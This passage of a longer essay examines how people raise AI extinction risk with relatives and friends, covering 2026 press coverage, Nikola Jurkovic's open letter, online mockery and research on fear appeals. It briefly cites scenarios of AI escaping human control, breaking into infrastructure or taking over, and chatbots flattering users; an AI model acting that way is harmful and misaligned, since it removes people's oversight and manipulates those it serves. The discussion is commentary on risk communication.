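The trend in the table is less clear than it looks, because the publications differ from year to year. Dotan and Weber's readers had money in technology companies, so a guide for them would have started with the bubble in any year. A fair comparison would need the same newspaper to publish a guide every year. The New York Times headline is still significant, because the paper has millions of readers and its editors thought enough of them might discuss AI catastrophe over dinner to need advice. But editors give this kind of advice about subjects that start fights, so the guide is stronger evidence that the subject has become common than that relatives have become kinder about it.

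Many family arguments about AI have nothing to do with extinction, and the Wired article includes an example. Omni's Swedish summary, *Efter Trump och abort* ("After Trump and abortion"), says the article features Sophie, a 27-year-old in North Carolina who has never used ChatGPT or Claude. She fears that AI will make people worse at thinking for themselves. Several of her relatives love it, and she was dreading the conversation. If a relative teased her for refusing to use a chatbot, he wouldn't be ridiculing the idea that AI could kill everyone, but someone counting family arguments about AI could easily include both kinds of dispute.

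The article quotes Matt Lundquist, a psychologist in New York, who thinks these arguments are often more about the generations' different prospects than about the technology. He recommends avoiding the subject unless people are curious about each other's views. That is sensible advice for keeping the peace, but someone who is worried might wait years for a relative to become curious.

### Nikola Jurkovic's letter to his family

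On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic published an open letter to his family on X called "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". Jurkovic works at METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said it was the first Thanksgiving on which he wasn't sure his family would live to see the next, according to *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026).

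He thought there was about an even chance that humanity would be "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 unless companies deliberately and substantially slowed the development of the most advanced AI. He also saw a 5–20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because an AI had taken over or something had badly disrupted daily life.

Both numbers, like the AI Impacts median, cover more than extinction. The coin toss includes futures in which people survive but lose control, and the 5–20% includes disruption that most people might live through, such as a long failure of the banking system. He warned that something "much more disruptive than COVID" could happen in 2027. The pandemic is a useful comparison for relatives who remember spending a Christmas apart.

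Jurkovic was most worried about three dangers:

- An AI system could get out of control and break into critical infrastructure.
- People could use AI to help make biological weapons.
- Political and business leaders could hand too many decisions to machines.

He thought AI could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027. Even without a catastrophe, he expected most of today's jobs to disappear within a decade, and said that plans for education, careers and having children could fail within one to five years. The predictions about jobs and family plans may have affected his relatives most, since the two fathers in the earlier accounts reacted more strongly to retirement savings and jobs than to the end of the world.

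Jurkovic advised families to keep about two weeks of food and water at home, along with some cash in case online banking stops working. Governments give much the same advice about storms and power cuts. It wouldn't help against an AI that wanted everyone dead, and a sceptical relative might mock it for that reason. But it makes sense for the disruption he included in his estimate for 2027, and it gives a frightened relative something to do right away. He also asked people to raise the subject with their political representatives, to support strict international rules, and to encourage scientists, economists and philosophers to work on the problem.

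Jurkovic said the probabilities were his own assessments, and he had previously acknowledged that he sees more risk than many of his peers. Some of that caution disappeared as the letter spread. Two days after he published it, the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle ran an agency report headlined *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). The headline leaves out his condition that development doesn't slow down, so a reader could think he put the risk at 50% whatever anyone did. Faisal's headline keeps the condition but presents the 50% as the chance of survival, although Jurkovic's estimate included futures in which people survive.

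Both publications covered the letter seriously. Faisal mentioned Hinton's 10% estimate, a call by about 400 scientists for an international oversight body, and a United Nations scientific panel's brief on AI escaping human control. Doocy had presented Yudkowsky as one man with an alarming opinion, but by late 2026 a reporter could easily cite respected scientists and institutions with similar concerns. However, coverage can be respectful without being sympathetic, and news articles rarely include the rudest replies to a post.

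Faisal doesn't report how Jurkovic's family responded. Their reaction would be much better evidence about private conversations than any newspaper's, but it would still be an unusual case because strangers can read an open letter, and few people would want to call their son silly in public.

### The people who mocked the guide

On the day Jurkovic published his letter, Justine Moore, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, mocked the New York Times guide on X. She wrote that the guide contained "some remarkable stuff" and added, "yes, this is real". She later said she had changed her mind, and that the Wired article about families fighting over AI was her favourite "in this genre".

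Twitchy (2026), a conservative American site that collects posts from X, used her jokes in an article. It presented the guide as the press's latest attempt to divide families on national holidays, and cited advice the New York Times gave after the 2016 election on talking to people who "voted the other way". It also suggested that something had to replace climate change as the reason "we're all gonna die", since even the alarmists no longer agreed about climate change.

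Moore and Twitchy were laughing at a newspaper for telling people how to talk to their own families. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high could find that funny too. But Twitchy's comparison with climate change also encourages readers to dismiss AI researchers' warning as another false alarm without looking at the evidence, especially if they already think climate scientists exaggerate.

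The letter and the guide appeared within days of each other and dealt with the same fear, but the documented mockery was aimed at the guide. People may have been gentler with Jurkovic because he said he feared for his own family, or because a newspaper's dinner-table tips are easier to mock. Either way, people may listen more kindly to a daughter who says "I'm scared about this" than to one who brings advice from the New York Times.

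### Jokes about the people who build it

Some of the ridicule in 2026 came from people who already took the danger seriously. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collects warnings from nine researchers and executives, most of them still working at AI companies, and adds sarcastic remarks about many of them. Its main question for all of them is "what took you all so long?" It also asks whether making a plan for alignment isn't the job of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and points out that an OpenAI employee who calls extinction possible is also "heartened" by a company that helped to create the danger.

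In 2023, jokes about AI extinction usually implied that only a fool would believe in it. The joke in Zeteo is that people who do believe in it are still building the technology. This is harder for researchers to dismiss because its premise is that they are sincere. An AI engineer who tells her brother that AI may kill everyone can expect him to ask why she still works on it, a question he wouldn't ask someone in another field.

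Some of Zeteo's readers were unconvinced too. One called the article "blatant fear-mongering" and asked how AI was supposed to kill people within a decade. Another wondered why anyone would worry when people only wanted to book a faster flight. The first reader was rude but had a fair point, because the article repeatedly expressed alarm but explained little about how the catastrophe would happen.

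Some mockery also comes from boredom, and this kind probably became more common as the warnings piled up. Tynan Files' *Yes, AI will destroy us all one day. What's for lunch?* compares another letter from concerned scientists to a television series that everyone has already watched, and the danger to the great earthquake that Californians know is coming. It calls the warnings too vague to be useful, but it doesn't call the scientists mad. Most Californians go about their day without thinking about the earthquake, though many also bolt their bookcases to the wall. A speaker who meets this kind of boredom may do better to suggest a precaution than to repeat the warning.

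### Whether jokes have become rarer

Even if somebody counted the jokes, the count could be misleading, because the number of jokes can rise while their share of posts falls. Suppose there were 1,000 posts about AI extinction risk in one month of 2023, and 500 of them made fun of it. If there were 100,000 posts in September 2026 and 10,000 made fun of it, the share that were jokes would have fallen from half to a tenth. But there would be 20 times as many jokes, and someone who spends a lot of time online could reasonably feel that ridicule had never been worse. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on which sites the researcher searched.

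The evidence suggests that ridicule has become less common in mainstream news, where interviewers and reporters now treat the warning seriously. The evidence about the public is much weaker, because it comes from a few memorable episodes with different speakers and audiences. Reporters who covered the warning seriously also didn't always agree with it. The Hindustan Times article describes the view that AI will lead to human extinction as a "fringe opinion among industry experts", although it also reports politicians, executives and churchgoers asking about it.

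Several events in 2026 could explain a change in tone, including the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' letter and calls by AI executives for a slower pace. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI research, says that people had warned about AI risk for years without getting wider attention. He thinks the break-in and OpenAI's claim of a mathematical breakthrough made the public more receptive before Coxon gave his warning. He adds that fear sells, which could explain why so many people heard the warning, but not why fewer laughed at it. His account fits the timing, but there is no way to test whether the public would have reacted differently without the break-in.

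Soares told the Hindustan Times that the message "never broke containment until now", meaning that it had stayed within a small circle. If most people hadn't heard the warning before September 2026, they couldn't have mocked it, which suggests that ridicule was never the main obstacle.

### Party colours

Twitchy is a conservative site, and in November 2026 a conservative reader could easily have concluded that fear of AI was a liberal habit. People who take the danger seriously can give the same impression. In *Begun the AI Wars Have*, Charlie Sykes (2026), a conservative commentator who became a prominent critic of Trump, argued that warnings of human extinction deserve some attention, but he first mocked the president's promise of $5,000 for every adult and complained about the price of oil. A Trump voter whose sister sent him the article might well stop reading before the part about extinction.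 One of the readers who wrote to the Los Angeles Times doubted the president's reassurance about AI partly because Trump had also promised a short war in Iran.

Still, many conservatives were worried about AI. In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) called for keeping humans in charge of the technology. Its supporters included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as trade unions, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. Supporting that aim did not require believing that AI might kill everyone. Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, called chatbots' tendency to flatter users "kind of satanic". At a church Bible study in Miami in September, the Reverend Christopher Benek got several questions about AI, and one of his worship leaders told him that this felt "next level" because it was everywhere in the press.

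So the jokes have become political faster than the worry has. A conservative father may have laughed at Twitchy's article and still have questions about AI for his pastor. His daughter will find it easier to discuss those questions with him if she doesn't start by citing a newspaper he dislikes or saying what she thinks of the president.

Friends can also be less receptive to concerns about AI than television interviewers are. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, watched Coxon's CNN interview and texted the clip to her group chats, hoping to persuade people that they trusted AI too much and should use it less. A few agreed, but she told the Hindustan Times that others "think I'm the weird friend".

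## Why many conversations end unresolved, and what follows them

Many people who raise AI extinction risk don't get an answer, even a dismissive one. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared an essay arguing that capitalism will lead AI to wipe out humanity. Some people joked or avoided the subject, and others said "Yeah, I read it." Because no one had pointed out a flaw, the writer concluded that readers were rejecting the argument's emotional consequences, not its logic.

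It is hard to explain why so many of these conversations trail off, because people can give the same reply for different reasons. A friend who says "Yeah, I read it" may be frightened or bored, or may have found a flaw and decided not to spend the evening discussing it.

### Proposed explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues think listeners may be defending themselves against thoughts of death. They rely on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people anxious, and people respond by protecting their self-esteem and existing beliefs. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. PauseAI also blames denial of death, and asks speakers to be kind about it because everyone denies death to some extent.

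Evidence from other subjects gives this explanation little support. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of many experiments on frightening messages, mostly about health and safety, and tested three predictions from the theory. One was that a warning against tanning should work less well if it mentions death, because people who tan to feel attractive will cling to the habit. The results supported none of the three. This is a reason to doubt that the word "dies" in a book title makes people stop listening. It doesn't refute the theory, because the analysis counted a message as mentioning death only if it used the word.

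Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a possible counterexample to their explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, was full of death but still influenced public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, AI extinction may be hard to discuss mainly because listeners have no past case to picture.

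They explain why this matters by citing the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. This effect concerns memory, so it doesn't explain why a man who remembers the conversation well does nothing afterwards. A first-hand account gives the broader idea some support. A parent wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that, on reflection, the worst part of extinction seemed to be the loss of everything good that might happen over trillions of years, but the parent's feelings were mostly about a son who might not reach adulthood. One of the parent's friends had discussed the risk with several people, but it only "clicked" when someone in a similar family situation reacted strongly to it.

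People also find it hard to judge how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. In the story of the chessboard, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The ninth square holds 256 grains and the tenth holds 512. Someone who expected each later square to hold 256 more than the one before would predict 3,072 grains on the twentieth, which actually holds 524,288. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which highly educated people made this kind of mistake even when they knew about it.

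A relative who underestimates how quickly repeated doubling adds up may think the danger from AI is much further away than it is. He may also have a good reason to doubt that the doubling will continue, since nothing can double forever. Poor intuition about growth also can't explain why some listeners agree that catastrophe could come within ten years and then change the subject to football.

PauseAI emphasises trust that smart people are in charge and normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate a disaster and carry on as usual. It cites an article reporting that survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before leaving, and that around 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. Carrying on as usual is easier to defend for a listener at dinner, who has heard a forecast that experts dispute, than for people who have minutes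 to react to something already happening.

It is also unclear whom listeners would be trusting, since most people in the Quinnipiac poll distrusted the heads of AI companies. Listeners may assume that a government or a group of scientists will step in. PauseAI tells the story of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer whose managers didn't believe him when he predicted that the space shuttle *Challenger* would blow up in 1986. His story is a good reason not to rely on the people in charge, but it doesn't show that relatives do rely on them.

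All of this research is on other topics. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their use of it as inferential and say they lack direct experimental evidence about AI.

### Threats with and without a remedy

The theory behind low efficacy is more developed. PauseAI compares the moment the risk sinks in to a cancer diagnosis that the patient can do nothing about. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) uses her extended parallel process model to explain how people respond to that kind of news.

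In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the danger would be and how likely it is to affect him. If he isn't worried, he stops there. If he is, he asks whether anything would reduce the danger and whether he could do it. If he thinks so, he tries to control the danger. Otherwise, he tries to control his fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating him.

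| What the listener believes | After a warning about skin cancer | After a warning about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is small or has nothing to do with him | Forgets about it | "Interesting. Is there any more rice?" |
| The danger is serious and he can help to reduce it | Buys sunscreen | "Who do I write to?" |
| The danger is serious and nothing he does will help | Tries not to think about it | "Can we not do this? Is there any more rice?" |

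A son who hears only the question about the rice may decide that his father hasn't understood, and make the danger sound worse. That might work if his father thought the danger was trivial. If his father is already frightened, the model predicts that he will retreat further. The son would do better to ask his father whether the idea worries him, and to accept that his father may have thought about it and found it unconvincing.

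Witte uses the term "critical point" for when a threat starts to outweigh the available remedy. Suppose a mother rates her ability to do anything about AI at 5 out of 10. As her sense of the threat rises from 2 to 4, she becomes more willing to write to her representative. If her daughter keeps pressing until it reaches 8, the mother gives up on the letter and stops answering her daughter's calls.

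Witte lists nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology among the hazards that people dread and feel least able to reduce. AI extinction risk probably belongs with them. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear power stations in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. A speaker who spends twenty minutes on how AI could escape human control and one minute on what anyone could do about it may have the proportions backwards. The writer A. Nobody had told readers that nothing could stop extinction, and on Witte's model could hardly have expected more of a response than "Yeah, I read it."

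Witte's model is harder to apply to politics than to sunscreen. Sunscreen reduces the risk of skin cancer whatever anyone thinks of it, but people who agree about AI extinction risk can still disagree about whether a protest does any good. Witte treats angry protests by people who live near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, as denial is, while PauseAI recommends protests as a way of controlling the danger.

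### What experiments on frightening messages found

The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues covers 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In each experiment, some people received a frightening message, and the others received a milder one or none. The researchers then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person who received the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

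Frightening messages worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective or that they were capable of taking it. Those without either statement had weaker effects but did not backfire on average. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that they could find no circumstances in which frightening messages backfire. This is reassuring for speakers who worry that one alarming conversation will turn a relative against the subject. It also counts against the strongest version of the theory, summarised in ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, that frightening messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

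Results varied widely between the experiments behind the average. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 study, a frightening message had a large effect, 0.81, when it included a statement about efficacy, and no effect without one. Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 study of exercise found its largest effect, 1.42, among people who received no such statement, although each comparison involved only 40 people. In Powell's 1965 study of men, attitudes shifted by 0.84 in the intended direction when the threat was to the listener's family, hardly at all when it was to the nation, and by 0.52 in the opposite direction when it was to the listener himself. Each of Powell's comparisons involved fewer than 30 people, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the case of the parent whose fear was mostly about a son.

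Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues found negative effects. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that American health organisations are also divided, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring frightening messages and the Drug Free Action Alliance opposing them.

Even if the average is right, it may not apply to AI. Participants were about 23 years old on average, and most of the experiments concerned things people can do for their own health or safety. A tetanus injection protects the person who has it whatever the neighbours do, but someone who writes to their representative about AI gains nothing unless many other people write too, the politicians act and the resulting law works. A speaker can't honestly promise all of that. Participants could also usually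 take the danger for granted, since few doctors dispute that smoking kills people.

Most of the experiments measured results within a day, and many recorded only what people thought or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the articles, by Sato and Takasaki, measured what people did. It found that adding a frightening message to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination. A father who says he will write a letter about AI may not write one, even if he means to.

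More encouragingly, frightening messages worked better when they asked for a single action than when they asked for a lasting habit. If the same is true of AI, "Would you sign this?" should work better than "You ought to be doing something about this." PauseAI suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a group. It says these actions have a real impact but gives no evidence. A speaker can truthfully say that a letter is easy to send, but should be more careful about saying it will work.

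Asking someone to act on a smaller danger might also help with the larger one. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots harming children will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could make a catastrophe less likely. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. If Martin signs Joanna's petition because of his granddaughter's homework, he may help reduce a risk he doesn't believe in, or he may only help bring in an age limit.

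### Jokes that don't demand an answer

David Africa often jokes about AI killing everyone, which makes more sense if many listeners have no answer. A friend can laugh without deciding whether the claim is true or what to do about it, and either of them can bring it up again later.

Another writer described an AI safety researcher explaining his work in a kitchen. The researcher wanted to build a small AI that people could fully understand, then use it to check that a superintelligent one shared human values. He compared this to "creating Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla". When the writer said this metaphor wasn't reassuring, the researcher cheerfully agreed that he and his colleagues weren't very hopeful. He later mentioned that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Over the next few weeks, the writer wondered about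 paying less into a pension too.

The joke kept the conversation friendly, but the listener remembered the pensions. The father who was horrified that his child wasn't saving for retirement had responded to the same kind of evidence. A speaker who only jokes doesn't give the listener that evidence.

Some jokes are also hard to answer. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy quotes Matthew Gray, who has multiple sclerosis and is a board member of a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Gray said he wasn't very worried about the disease because he was "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". Ozy objected that someone who expects another 47 years of life would be pretty upset to get only five. That was a good response because it treated the remark as something Gray believed.

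If people who expect to die from AI joke about it, a listener's joke doesn't show that he is avoiding the argument. He may understand exactly how the speaker feels.

### What listeners do afterwards

Often nothing visible follows these conversations. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, a writer tried accepting that there was a non-negligible chance of extinction and asked what followed for one person's life. People at least know how to do their bit about climate change, but the writer could see nothing to do about AI, felt "blank" and went for a run. This is close to what Witte's model predicts, although the writer was not refusing to think about the danger, having published an essay on it.

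When a listener goes on living as before, that is weak evidence that they didn't believe the warning. One reader of Ozy's article noticed that people who expected superintelligence soon had made rather mundane changes to their lives, and wondered whether they really believed it, but then suggested that holidays and childcare might be the best things to do anyway. Jurkovic writes in *Mourning a life without AI* that he looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another, which nobody who saw him wearing them would have guessed.

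Some people return to the subject months later, and not always because they have heard a better argument. One man in his thirties had known about the danger for some time, but first felt he would die soon when he fell ill during a run of alarming AI news. Daniel Roher's friends and family began asking him about the danger roughly six months after his film came out. The closest thing to follow-up data comes from the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed. Those researchers had agreed to discuss the subject, so a lasting effect is probably less common among relatives who heard the case over lunch.

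Other people become distressed. The parent who wrote about their son cried after reading *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. One of the parent's acquaintances was low and depressed for a couple of months when AI progressed faster than expected. These accounts come from people who already took the risk very seriously, so they can't show how often a single conversation distresses a relative. They are still a good reason for a speaker to get in touch a few days later, especially with someone who tends to be anxious.

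A frightened person may not want more discussion of AI. In February 2023, someone posted *If you think AGI/superintelligence might be near, how do you deal?* on an online forum and asked people not to debate whether it was near. Some replies suggested meditation and books about living with the nuclear bomb. Unlike Häggström, this person had asked for comfort. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022) had offered similar advice, such as being gentle with oneself and not acting rashly. Its author later stood by the advice but admitted that it wasn't a full answer to expecting the destruction of everything he valued.

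People can avoid a feeling without avoiding the problem behind it. Witte argues that the more people try to control their fear, the less they do about the danger, as when someone who denies the threat of AIDS doesn't ask a partner to use a condom. But the parent on the forum avoided dwelling on their son's possible death partly to stay productive, and thought people's duty was to improve the world, not to feel its sadness.

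Some people act before they are frightened. A man with a computer science degree wrote on LessWrong that he was convinced superintelligence might come very soon and that people would never be able to trust it. He described himself as a member of the public who "isn't frightened-enough yet", but he had tried several times that year to help with communication and politics.
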